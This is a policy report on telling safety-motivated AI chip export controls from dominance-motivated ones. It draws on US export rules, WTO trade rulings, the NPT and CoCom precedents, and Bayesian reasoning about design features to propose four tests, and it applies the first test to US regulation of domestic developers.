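# How to tell safety-motivated AI chip controls from dominance-motivated ones

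## AI chip controls and the dispute over their purpose

AI chip controls are government rules that restrict who may buy, receive or use the specialised processors that developers need to train and run advanced AI. The United States has applied such rules to China since October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly. Officials justify them by pointing to what hostile states could do with powerful AI. Critics in China and elsewhere say the rules are meant to keep the United States ahead and that the talk of danger is an excuse.

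### How the controls work

Developers of AI need data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, so a government that wants to influence who builds advanced AI has little hope of containing them, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why this makes compute the easiest of the three to govern. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed. Very few firms make them.

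*The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) estimates that Nvidia, an American designer, holds 88 percent of the world market in graphics processors for AI. It also reports that TSMC of Taiwan manufactures more than 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that the Dutch firm ASML has an effective monopoly on the machines that print their finest circuits. Some of these figures are a few years old, and China has meanwhile built a parallel industry around Huawei's Ascend chips. Still, this concentration explains how one government's rules can reach most of the world's supply.

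The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces those rules. It mainly does so by requiring a firm to get a licence before it exports a listed item, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and never pass through the US, so BIS also relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology.

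A licence requirement can amount to a ban or to little more than paperwork, depending on how BIS treats applications. A presumption of denial means BIS refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve. Case-by-case review is looser, with BIS weighing each application on its facts.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends largely on how powerful the chips are and where the customer is based. The US measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, and so does one that performs 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The regulations also list countries by group, and the most important group here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

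Researchers have proposed a different kind of control that would work after a chip is delivered. These hardware-enabled mechanisms are features built into or attached to the chip that report, verify or limit how its owner uses it. For example, Sastry and colleagues discuss physically limiting the connections between chips so that an owner could not wire a large number of them into one machine. They caution that some ideas for governing compute still need basic research, though developers are already piloting others.

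Five rules mark the course of US policy:

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the limits after Nvidia sells modified, slightly slower chips to Chinese buyers.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts the world's countries into three levels of access to American chips.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau.
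- November 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends licensing to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau.

The Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and formally did so in November 2026.

The latest rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026 to replace the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order makes the new term the preferred one in official federal documents. Only the name has changed, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip, and the phrase does not imply machines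 that surpass human ability.

### Three possible aims

A safety-motivated control is a restriction meant to lower the chance of catastrophe from AI, whoever builds it. One enforcement idea from Sastry and colleagues, multiparty control, would serve this aim by allowing a risky training run only with the consent of more than one party. The danger comes from the run itself, so the check applies whether the developer is in California or Hangzhou.

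Rival-specific security is the aim of denying a named adversary military or intelligence uses of AI without restraining oneself. The November 2026 licence requirement for remote access fits this aim well. It applies to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers and posts for social media users, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption makes sense if the government is worried about weapons and spying, but it would be odd if the government mainly wanted to hold back Chinese commerce, since recommender systems are profitable.

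A dominance-motivated control is a restriction meant to keep one state or its firms technologically or economically ahead. For example, under the January 2026 rule, an exporter who wants to sell Nvidia's H200 chip or its equivalents to China must certify that the United States has sufficient supply of the product and that making it for China will not divert global foundry capacity, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's abstract. Both conditions give American customers priority, and neither concerns what the Chinese buyer does with the chips.

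Much of the public argument recognises only two motives, safety and dominance, but neither fully describes some controls. For example, defenders of a rule that keeps chips from a rival's weapons laboratories call it a safety measure because it mentions weapons of mass destruction, while critics call it a bid for dominance because it applies to only one country. The rule may come from a sincere fear of what the rival would do, yet it does nothing about the same AI system in the hands of the state that wrote the rule.

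Aiming for security and aiming for dominance can also lead to opposite policies. In 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier restrictions. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), a critical essay on the administration's AI strategy, recounts how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the policy by saying the United States would sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". His argument for selling was based on dominance. Security experts and former officials of the first Trump administration objected that the chips should stay in the United States, a disagreement that would be hard to explain if both sides were classed as seeking dominance.

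In practice, people mix the aims. The protesters' letter warned of a threat to America's "economic and military edge", combining security and dominance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the series of rules since October 2022 as part of an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for both military and civilian purposes. A single rule can serve more than one aim, so it is usually more useful to ask which aim best explains a particular provision.

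### The charge of technological hegemony

Wu and Shen (2025), two legal scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, make the fullest case against the controls in their Chinese-language article *Beleaguered Globalization*. They define technological hegemonism as leading technological powers' use of suppression and containment to hinder competitors. They treat it as one form of techno-nationalism, a term they trace to Robert Reich's writing in the 1980s on American policy towards Japan. They argue that techno-nationalism in developing countries is a defensive drive for self-reliance, shaped in China's case by the memory of semi-colonial weakness. In their view, it turns offensive in countries that already lead because those countries want to stop others from catching up.

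According to Wu and Shen, governments make this policy seem respectable by stretching the concept of national security to cover ordinary commerce. Governments also recast competition in technology as a contest between free and authoritarian values, which Wu and Shen think serves to legitimise blockades. Allies' participation, for instance through export agreements with the Netherlands and Japan, makes the policy look multilateral.

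Their best evidence is the Japanese precedent. In the 1980s the United States restricted joint projects with Japan and imports from it, and signed a semiconductor trade agreement. They write that Japan's chip industry then declined to about a tenth of the world market. Japan was a military ally, so fear of an enemy's weapons explains little of that episode, while the desire to stay ahead explains a good deal. The parallel is limited because the dispute with Japan was largely about trade in finished chips, while the present rules withhold chips and the means of making them.

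Other parts of the article fit its thesis less well. As proof that hegemonism harms those who practice it, Wu and Shen cite a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that a complete ban on semiconductor sales to China would cost the American industry 83 billion dollars a year in revenue. But a government that accepts losses on that scale must have a goal other than protecting its firms' sales, possibly a long-term lead or military security. Wu and Shen also praise China's own restrictions on critical materials as countermeasures, so their distinction between offensive and defensive controls depends heavily on who imposes them.

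They take the dangers of AI seriously. They name it beside nuclear energy as a potential doomsday technology and warn of terrible consequences if it develops without restraint. They argue that separate national development and unilateral controls make such restraint harder to achieve. The talk that they say legitimises hegemony is about security and ideology, and little of it concerns AI safety in the narrow sense.

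Berkeley researchers Gupta and Reddie (2026) make a version of the charge that does concern safety. In *The LLM Mirage*, they attack the assumption that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on how much compute went into it. They call policy built on that assumption "security-through-scarcity", since it supposes that the world becomes safer as fewer people have chips. For countries of the Global South, they argue, this amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment", because local developers cannot get hardware and have to rent software or infrastructure from the North. Meanwhile, the controls don't cover the AI that actually harms people in those countries, such as imported surveillance and biometric systems, because it doesn't need frontier-scale compute.

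Gupta and Reddie argue that Washington never settled what "weaponisation" of AI means, so no fixed standard tied the thresholds to a harm, and the debate drifted towards industrial advantage. This explanation does not require bad faith. They point out that when the Commerce Department announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy but did not address the misuse the rule was supposed to prevent. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of H200-class chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, which a legal analysis on JD Supra puts at 25 percent. A revenue share does not make dangerous use less likely. This seems to be strong evidence that the purpose of the controls changed, but weaker evidence of what it was in 2022.

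Many arguments in this debate rely on the story of a race between the United States and China, which an essay in Phenomenal World criticizes directly. The cover of the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has the tagline "Winning the Race". According to the essay, business and financial elites in both countries stoke the fear of being left behind and profit from it, while the real contest is over whose infrastructure the rest of the world will depend on. Poorer countries get leased access to AI platforms, with little chance to learn the technology and build their own firms. Officials have used the race story to justify first withholding chips from China and then selling them. Ereli reaches a related conclusion from the study of international power and classes export controls as an instrument of "compute coercion". He observes that presidents have changed the rules, but that both administrations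 have treated access to chips as America's to grant or withhold.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, describes how an idea from AI safety became part of a trade war. People worried about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, popularised the idea that compute was a chokepoint. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others, drew attention to this idea. The early concern was misuse by anyone. The essay argues that in 2021 and 2022 this concern narrowed to China, as a state that might abuse advanced AI or reach human-level AI first and gain a decisive advantage. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, tied compute to national security in a speech in autumn 2022, and the October rules followed. The essay also says that Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned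 with catastrophic risks, supported the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, and that several of the centre's former staff worked on the controls in government.

The intellectual link is real. Brundage and Avin also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Sastry and colleagues. In that paper, however, they treat export controls as one existing use of compute among several, and list the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI this way. The link cannot show that the safety argument was a pretext. It could equally mean that officials borrowed a tool from safety researchers for their own purpose, or that researchers came to believe that the danger lay in China. The essay's sharper claim is that the controls, by shutting China out, block the international agreement on AI safety that their original advocates wanted. Whether keeping a lead over rivals could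 itself make the world safer is a separate argument.

### The official answer

In the November 2026 rule, BIS argues that large amounts of compute allow a company to train and run models that can support military and intelligence work, including more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional arms, coordinated cyber-espionage and sabotage, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. The American government's case does not depend on any theory about AI escaping human control. The United States already required a licence to ship advanced chips to companies based in D:5 countries, but that requirement would achieve little if those companies could rent the same chips in a third country. BIS therefore presents the control on remote access as a logical extension of the existing rule.

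The government can also point to restraint. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies only above a threshold of 12 million TPP. That is about 570 chips at 21,000 TPP each, the upper limit for chips now eligible for case-by-case sale in China. Applications under the new rule also get case-by-case review, and the same document abolishes the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the agency to promoting American technology around the world for legitimate commercial purposes. A state trying to keep other countries technologically underdeveloped would hardly do that. A defender might add that such a state would not allow H200 sales to China at all, even with the customer screening and independent testing that the Bureau attached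 to them in January 2026.

The choice of D:5 suggests another reply to the complaint that the rules are one-sided. The United States refuses to sell arms to the countries in this group, and nobody expects a state that imposes an arms embargo to disarm itself. If large-scale compute is a military asset, the United States doesn't need to limit its own compute to justify the controls either.

This is a serious argument for security against specific rivals, but a weak one for safety, because the threat it describes comes from "certain foreign actors" and not from advanced AI as such. The accusation of hiding behind safety therefore applies more strongly to those who promoted compute controls as a way to prevent catastrophe than to BIS.

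The US government is also open about wanting to lead. The Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the January 2025 order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global AI dominance for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. BIS lists "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" in its mission statement. The home page of the official site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* declares a race and adds, "We intend to win it." Officials would say that leadership and security support each other, and perhaps they do. But official statements will then cite both every time, so they cannot show which of the two a given rule is for.

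The design of a rule is harder to adjust to an audience. An outsider can examine it with four tests:

- Does the control bind the controlling state's own developers as it binds everyone else?
- Who holds the power to enforce it: one government alone, or several parties that can check each other?
- Do its triggers track catastrophic risk, meaning a capability or scale of AI thought able to cause mass harm, or do they track a customer's nationality and a competitor's progress?
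- Does the controlling state offer access to chips or compute in exchange for safe conduct, or for something else, such as money or political alignment?

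## How to infer a control's purpose from its design

The four tests for a control's purpose are based on what the control does and to whom, not on what its drafters wanted. Trade tribunals have worked this way for decades, and their reasons also apply to chip controls.

### Why motives make poor evidence

A control rarely has one author with one aim. The Export Control Act of 1949, which historians usually treat as an early weapon of the Cold War, gave the US Commerce Department peacetime power over exports of important goods and technical knowledge. Phenomenal World's *Cold Controls* (2023), a review of a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige, draws on the Congressional record to describe a mixed coalition behind the act. Some supporters wanted to keep scarce goods at home to hold down prices. Others wanted to steady supplies to Western Europe, or to keep military equipment from the Soviet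 Union. The bill nearly failed over edible oils, which southern Democrats wanted to sell abroad. Because members voted for the same text for different reasons, we can't attribute a single purpose to Congress.

Rules also outlast the people who wrote them. The Biden administration issued the chip controls of October 2022, and the Trump administration has since loosened some parts and extended others. Even a full record of what the drafters thought in 2022 would not settle what purpose the rules serve today.

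Public statements are also weak evidence because officials choose them for effect. *Crossing the Nuclear Analogy Trap* (Su and Jia, 2025), a Chinese-language article by two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes two ways that historical comparisons become linked to policies. Some people believe the comparison and draw the policy from it, while others already want the policy and pick a comparison to win support for it. Su and Jia put American hawks' talk of a new Cold War in the second group. A listener can't tell the two groups apart from their speeches alone.

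Talk of danger is weak evidence that a control is meant for safety, because a government seeking dominance could also use it to win over allies, who are more likely to join a restriction about weapons than one about market share. Remarks that fit poorly with the official case, such as Lutnick's about addiction to American technology, are stronger evidence of a control's purpose.

The terms of a rule are better evidence of its purpose because thresholds, exemptions and licence conditions determine who gets chips, and officials who insert a clause for show must accept its effects. Outsiders can also read the same text and check one another's interpretations. But drafters make mistakes and bargain clauses away, and those who know what outsiders look for can add a clause that has no practical effect.

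### How trade tribunals read a measure

The World Trade Organization (WTO) refers trade disputes between governments to expert panels, and its rules allow appeals to a standing Appellate Body. Its main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), lets a government tax spirits as heavily as it likes, but forbids it to tax imports more than competing domestic products "so as to afford protection" to the domestic ones.

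Japan taxed shochu, a local spirit, more lightly than whisky, gin, vodka and other drinks that compete with it. In *Japan – Alcoholic Beverages II* (1996), the WTO Appellate Body ruled against the tax and held that protection is "not an issue of intent", so panels need not sort through legislators' many reasons for a tax. They should examine its criteria and overall application, because its protective character usually shows in "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure of a measure".

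In an earlier dispute, in 1987, a panel had listed the features that in combination made Japan's liquor taxes protective. Japan taxed shochu at much lower rates. It also imposed high taxes on imported drinks in proportion to their price, and no tax of that kind on shochu. Japan made nearly all the shochu concerned, and drinkers could easily substitute one spirit for another. A low tax on shochu would have mattered less if foreign distillers had been able to sell shochu too, but high import duties made that difficult.

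The Appellate Body held that Japanese legislators' aims were irrelevant once the tax worked protectively, and it did not claim to have discovered them. Anyone who wants to know the purpose of a chip control has to go further and infer the aim that best explains how the rule works, and that inference can be wrong.

China lost a case that is closer to the dispute over chips. It had limited its exports of tungsten, molybdenum and rare earths, which are metals used in phones and hybrid cars. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained, and China defended quotas, including those on rare earths and tungsten, as conservation. Article XX(g) of the GATT excuses measures that conserve exhaustible resources only if the government also restricts production or consumption at home.

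In *China – Rare Earths* (2014), the Appellate Body confirmed that panels may concentrate on a measure's design and structure. Its main reasons were that markets fluctuate, so a ruling based on results could differ from one year to the next, and that it is hard to prove a measure caused what happened after it. Effects that anyone could predict from the text still count, and evidence of actual effects can confirm them.

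The panel found that China's domestic limits on extraction and production did not counterbalance its export quotas. China argued that the quotas encouraged foreign users to recycle and look for substitutes. But a quota that keeps material in the country also encourages domestic users to consume more, an effect the panel described as "perverse signals", and most of the rare earths China produced were used in China. China could not point to anything in its system that would cancel this effect. The Appellate Body upheld the finding that Article XX(g) did not excuse the quotas.

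The Appellate Body did correct the panel on how closely restrictions on domestic users must match those on foreign users. Even-handedness is part of the article's own wording, not an extra condition, and a government need not spread the burden equally between the two groups. But the domestic restrictions must be "real" and not merely "on the books", especially where domestic users consume much of the resource, and they must reinforce the restriction on trade. The Appellate Body added that it would be difficult to conceive of a measure that burdened foreign users significantly more and still met every requirement.

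A safety control on chips need not slow American and Chinese developers by the same amount. But if many of the largest training runs take place in the country that wrote the rule, a limit that applies only abroad leaves much of the supposed danger in place.

The United States itself argued in this case for "broad structural correspondence" between the limits on exports and the limits at home. The European Union treated correspondence as a matter of evidence, arguing that if the two sets of limits pursue conservation incoherently, that raises doubts about whether they are genuine conservation measures. The first of the four tests applies this argument to AI.

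A measure that satisfies Article XX(g) must also satisfy the article's opening paragraph, which prohibits arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination "between countries where the same conditions prevail" and any "disguised restriction on international trade". In their study of the rare earths case, Bond and Trachtman (2016) argue that this ban on discrimination is a suitable additional test of whether a conservation policy qualifies. The "same conditions" standard is also useful for chips. Under it, a government could refuse chips to a country that rejects inspections and sell them to one that accepts them, but it would struggle to justify treating two equally well-inspected buyers differently because of their nationality.

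### When a government pleads security

GATT's separate security exception, Article XXI, is much less demanding. A government may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or is taken during a war or other emergency in international relations. The article doesn't require matching restrictions at home and has no paragraph prohibiting disguised restrictions on trade.

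The negotiators saw the risk. An American delegate explained in 1947 that the exception could not be too tight, but also not so broad that governments would use security as cover for measures "which really have a commercial purpose" (reproduced in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025).

No panel interpreted the article until *Russia – Traffic in Transit* in 2019. Russia had restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. It claimed that only the government invoking the exception could judge its own security. The United States, a third party in the case, called the matter "non-justiciable", meaning that a panel had no legal standard for deciding it.

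The panel rejected both positions. It held that a panel can examine whether a war or emergency in fact exists, and that ordinary political or economic quarrels do not qualify. The government must also describe the interests at stake well enough to show that they are genuine, and it must give more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict. Its measures then need only meet a "minimum requirement of plausibility", and the government itself decides whether they are necessary.

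Russia won easily, even though it had described the emergency partly through a "hypothetical question" and the panel called its account of its interests "minimally satisfactory". *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an article on the ruling, finds obvious economic motives for the transit restrictions and questions whether Russia applied them in good faith. Under a test this lenient, a commercial measure can pass when there is a real conflict in the background.

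The two exceptions differ because governments use them to make different claims. A government that invokes conservation claims that a resource needs protection from all its users, including domestic ones, while a government that invokes security claims that somebody threatens it, so nobody expects matching restraint, as with an arms embargo. Safety-motivated control differs from rival-specific security in the same way.

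China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO on 12 December 2022, in a dispute known as DS615 (Kanth 2022, Third World Network). The Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* explains that China's request for consultations was the first step in a long procedure. Taiwan asked to join the talks in January 2023. In its reply, USTR, the office that represents the United States in trade disputes, reserved its position that the WTO cannot review questions of national security.

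No ruling has followed. Liu and Lee argue in *Strategic Stalemates* (2026) that commercial and dual-use chips fall outside the security exception. Washington could answer that the exception covers goods supplied "directly or indirectly" to a military establishment. If a panel followed the reasoning of 2019, it would probably ask the United States for a fuller explanation than Russia gave, since the United States and China are not in armed conflict. Even then, the losing party could stall the ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments to it.

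### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the second model. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a device before 1967, and forbids every other member to acquire such weapons. That looks like a charter for dominance, yet nearly every country has joined. The treaty and the arrangements around it give the other members something in return, and these provisions correspond to the four tests:

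- **Self-binding:** Article VI commits every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.
- **Enforcement:** Article III has the members without weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which answers to a board of many governments.
- **Triggers:** Article III also bars members from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to states without weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. Supplier countries keep a "trigger list" of such items, so called because exporting one triggers the safeguards. The list covers equipment that could help produce the material for a bomb, and an ally's order triggers them as surely as a rival's.
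- **Access:** Article IV affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and asks those who have it to share it.

One objection is that the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the treaty. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons. Article VI sets no deadline, and nobody inspects compliance with it. Suppliers have also been reluctant to share uranium enrichment technology, even with members in good standing, some of which regard this as a breach of Article IV. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, acknowledges the criticism that the treaty unfairly divides states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability from states that are not, and expects critics to say the same of any similar agreement on chips.

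This objection weakens the treaty as proof of anyone's good faith, but the treaty can still serve as a standard, because critics can accuse the nuclear powers of breaking a promise only if the text contains one. The objection also shows that a duty without a deadline or an inspector deserves only partial credit.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Belfield's description of the 2022 and 2023 chip rules as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". The comparison fits the part of the NPT that restricts what states can obtain. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would add more of the treaty's other elements. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that meet internationally agreed safeguards.

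### The Cold War embargo

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is an example of a control without such a bargain. Western governments set it up in 1949 to coordinate their embargo on the Soviet bloc, and it lasted until 1994. According to *Cold Controls*, the United States needed partners because countries such as Germany had deeper trading ties with Eastern Europe than it did. Members agreed on lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods to withhold, which limited their own exporters but not their arsenals or factories. No neutral body carried out inspections, and members did not promise the embargoed countries access if they behaved better.

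American licensing in the same period shows how closely such controls can follow alliances. In 1983, when Washington wanted Beijing's support against Moscow, the Commerce Department moved China into its most liberal category, alongside Western Europe and Japan. *Cold Controls* reports that the value of approved export licences for China rose from under 375 million dollars in 1980 to 5.5 billion in 1985. The chips and machines were no less useful to an army than before. President Reagan did offer China more high-technology trade if it stopped spreading missiles in the Middle East, but that was a bargain between two governments, and other countries could not qualify for the same terms by meeting a published standard.

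*Cold Controls* describes American controls in the 1950s as aimed at keeping a lead in nuclear weapons and frustrating Soviet industrial power. That description includes both rival-specific security and dominance, and a rule designed like CoCom's could serve either.

### The case against the nuclear analogy

Su and Jia think the nuclear comparison is misleading for three reasons. AI spreads more easily than nuclear technology because it depends on open research and has value only when people apply it widely. Its risks are also less well understood. Regulators know what the danger from nuclear technology is but not always where it is, whereas with AI nobody knows either, a condition Su and Jia call "common ignorance". Finally, countries already govern AI through many overlapping institutions, and a single central authority would fit poorly with them.

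They add that the comparison is politically harmful. It casts the United States and China as Cold War enemies and leaves out other countries. It may also remind latecomers of how the NPT restricted them, and so encourage them to race ahead before a similar regime shuts them out. They see the NPT itself as cooperation based on power and interest.

Most of this concerns whether nuclear-style controls would work for AI. Using the NPT as a yardstick requires only the assumption that a state which wants others to give something up for the common safety can be expected to offer restraint, inspection and access. The comparison also fits chips better than AI in general. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' lists has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. Even Su and Jia, who doubt that export controls can contain AI, recommend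 regulating the components that allow it to spread instead of its finished forms.

Two of their points affect the tests. If the NPT served the interests of the powerful, then a bargain in a treaty's text cannot prove that its drafters were high-minded, because they may have included the bargain only to win consent. And if nobody knows where catastrophic risk begins, even a government that cares only about safety will write poor thresholds, so a poor threshold is weaker evidence against a safety motive.

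### How much a feature proves

A feature of a control is evidence of the control's purpose only to the extent that it is more likely under one aim than under another. The odds of safety against dominance after seeing the feature equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the chance of seeing it if the aim is safety and divided by the chance of seeing it if the aim is dominance.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 percent of safety-motivated controls bind the controlling state's own developers, and that 10 percent of dominance-motivated controls do too, perhaps for show. An analyst initially thinks the two aims are equally likely. If a control binds the state's own developers, the odds become 80 to 10, or 8 to 1, in favour of safety. If it doesn't bind them, the odds become 90 to 20, or 4.5 to 1, in favour of dominance.

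An analyst who started with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of dominance would end up with different odds. Finding the feature would shift them to about 2.7 to 1 in favour of safety, and not finding it would shift them to 13.5 to 1 in favour of dominance. People who start with different odds can therefore agree on how strongly a feature counts as evidence and still disagree about the rule's purpose.

The presence and absence of a design feature need not be equally strong evidence of a control's purpose. International inspectors are hard to arrange, so suppose that only 30 percent of safety-motivated controls have them, against 2 percent of dominance-motivated ones. Finding inspectors then favors safety by 15 to 1, while not finding them favors dominance by only about 1.4 to 1. The same reasoning applies to Su and Jia's point about thresholds. A preamble about national security is even weaker evidence,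 since officials will write one whatever their motive.

An analyst choosing among safety, rival-specific security and dominance has to compare the aims in pairs. Suppose controls aimed at rival-specific security bind the home state's developers 10 percent of the time, the same rate as controls aimed at dominance. The absence of such limits then counts against safety but doesn't help distinguish security from dominance. The analyst needs other features for that, such as whether the controls restrict friendly competitors. Restricting them suggests dominance rather than security, because a state that wants to stay ahead has reason to hold them back, while a state worried about one enemy's army has little reason to.

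The easiest mistake is to treat features that tend to occur together as independent evidence. Suppose that multinational enforcement is also present in 80 percent of safety-motivated controls and 10 percent of dominance-motivated ones. An analyst who finds both features might multiply the two 8-to-1 ratios and report odds of 64 to 1 that the control is safety-motivated. That would be right only if, among controls with the same aim, having one feature didn't make the other more likely. But a state that accepts limits on itself will often have to let others check them, whatever its reasons.

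Suppose that, among controls that bind the home state, 90 percent of the safety-motivated ones and 60 percent of the dominance-motivated ones also have multinational enforcement. If an analyst already knows that a control binds the home state, learning that it has multinational enforcement multiplies the odds of a safety motive by only 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, which brings them to 12 to 1. Treating the two features as independent also overstates the evidence for dominance when both are missing, giving odds of 20 to 1 when the same figures support only about 7 to 1.

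Nobody has a set of past controls whose true aims are known, so analysts can't replace these invented numbers with measured ones. But they can usually defend a rough judgement that a feature is much more likely, or slightly more likely, under one aim than the other.

### The grades

Parts of the four tests appear in earlier work. The first comes from the trade cases. Ereli's account of compute coercion is close to the second, and Gupta and Reddie's criticism of the thresholds is close to the third. Sastry and colleagues discuss multiparty control, but as a way to govern training runs, not as evidence of motive. Belfield's proposal centers on exchanging access for safeguards, which he contrasts with export controls that offered no way to regain access. This report combines the four tests into a set, which none of these writers proposes.

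Each test yields one of four grades:

- **Met:** the control has the feature in a form that binds someone and that others can check, and it covers most of what the control covers.
- **Partly met:** the feature covers only some of the relevant people or chips, or it exists as a duty with no deadline or means of checking.
- **Not met:** the control could have had the feature and does not.
- **Not applicable:** the control could not have had the feature. A technical standard for locating chips, for instance, may leave the question of who can buy them to other rules, so it has no access to offer.

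The last two grades differ in what they prove. "Not met" is evidence, strong or weak, while "not applicable" leaves the odds where they were. A grade records whether a feature is there and not how much it weighs, and because the features are correlated, adding up the grades would repeat the mistake of multiplying 8 by 8. The two historical models show the scale in use:

| Test | NPT | CoCom |
|---|---|---|
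| Binds the controlling states | Partly met: a duty to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline | Not met: limits on exporters, none on members' own arsenals or industry |
| Shared enforcement | Met: international inspectors under a multinational board | Partly met: several governments, all on one side |
| Triggers track catastrophic risk | Met: items that could help produce material for a bomb | Not met: a broad range of goods, withheld according to destination |
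| Access in exchange for safe conduct | Met: peaceful technology under safeguards, though members dispute how fully suppliers deliver | Not met: no standard that an embargoed country could meet |

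## First test: whether the rules bind the controlling state's own developers

A government that restricts chips because advanced AI could cause a catastrophe has reason to worry about developers in its own country too, especially if they are ahead of everyone else. The first test checks whether its laws reflect that worry. It has three steps:

1. List each duty the control places on foreign users, such as getting a licence or staying under a limit on compute.
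2. For each one, look for a domestic duty of the same kind, meaning a duty that guards against the same danger.
3. Check whether the domestic duty has ever delayed or stopped a domestic developer.

The third step follows the rare earths ruling that domestic restrictions must be real. Restrictions can be real even if they haven't delayed any developer, because the law may be new or developers may have changed their plans to comply. If there have been no delays, the analyst should find out whether any official has the power to delay a developer.

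A domestic duty can match a foreign one by being symmetrical or equivalent. Symmetrical duties apply the same rule to everyone. For example, anyone who wants more than a certain number of chips might need a licence, whether in Nevada or Guangdong. Equivalent duties are different rules that give similar protection against the same danger. The American government can inspect a laboratory in Nevada, demand its records and fine its owner. It can do none of this in Guangdong, where withholding chips may be its only tool.

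Equivalence is a fairer standard than symmetry. A government that withheld chips abroad and inspected laboratories at home would fail a test of symmetry, even if the inspections stopped as many dangerous projects as the chip controls did. But equivalence is harder to judge, because it requires estimating how much protection each rule gives. It helps to compare what two firms, one at home and one abroad, would each have to do before training and releasing the same dangerous model.

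### American rules on American developers

A Chinese developer needs a licence to buy advanced chips or to rent large amounts of them abroad, so the American controls apply to it before it trains a model. An American developer can buy or rent as many chips as it can afford, and the November 2026 rule on remote access exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Because American developers face no matching duty at that stage, an equivalent one would have to apply later, when they train or release a model.

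The binding rules on US developers come from individual US states. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) surveys them alongside European and Chinese law. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, and fines those that don't. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 2027, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026. These laws may help officials learn that a model is dangerous, but SB 53 gives California no power to block its release.

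The US federal government relies on developers' cooperation to test frontier models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported in May 2026 that five American developers had testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that evaluates models before release. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told agencies to design a voluntary review. Under it, developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities.

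An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days for the review, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The final version states that the section on frontier models doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The same government requires foreign chip buyers to go through that kind of procedure.

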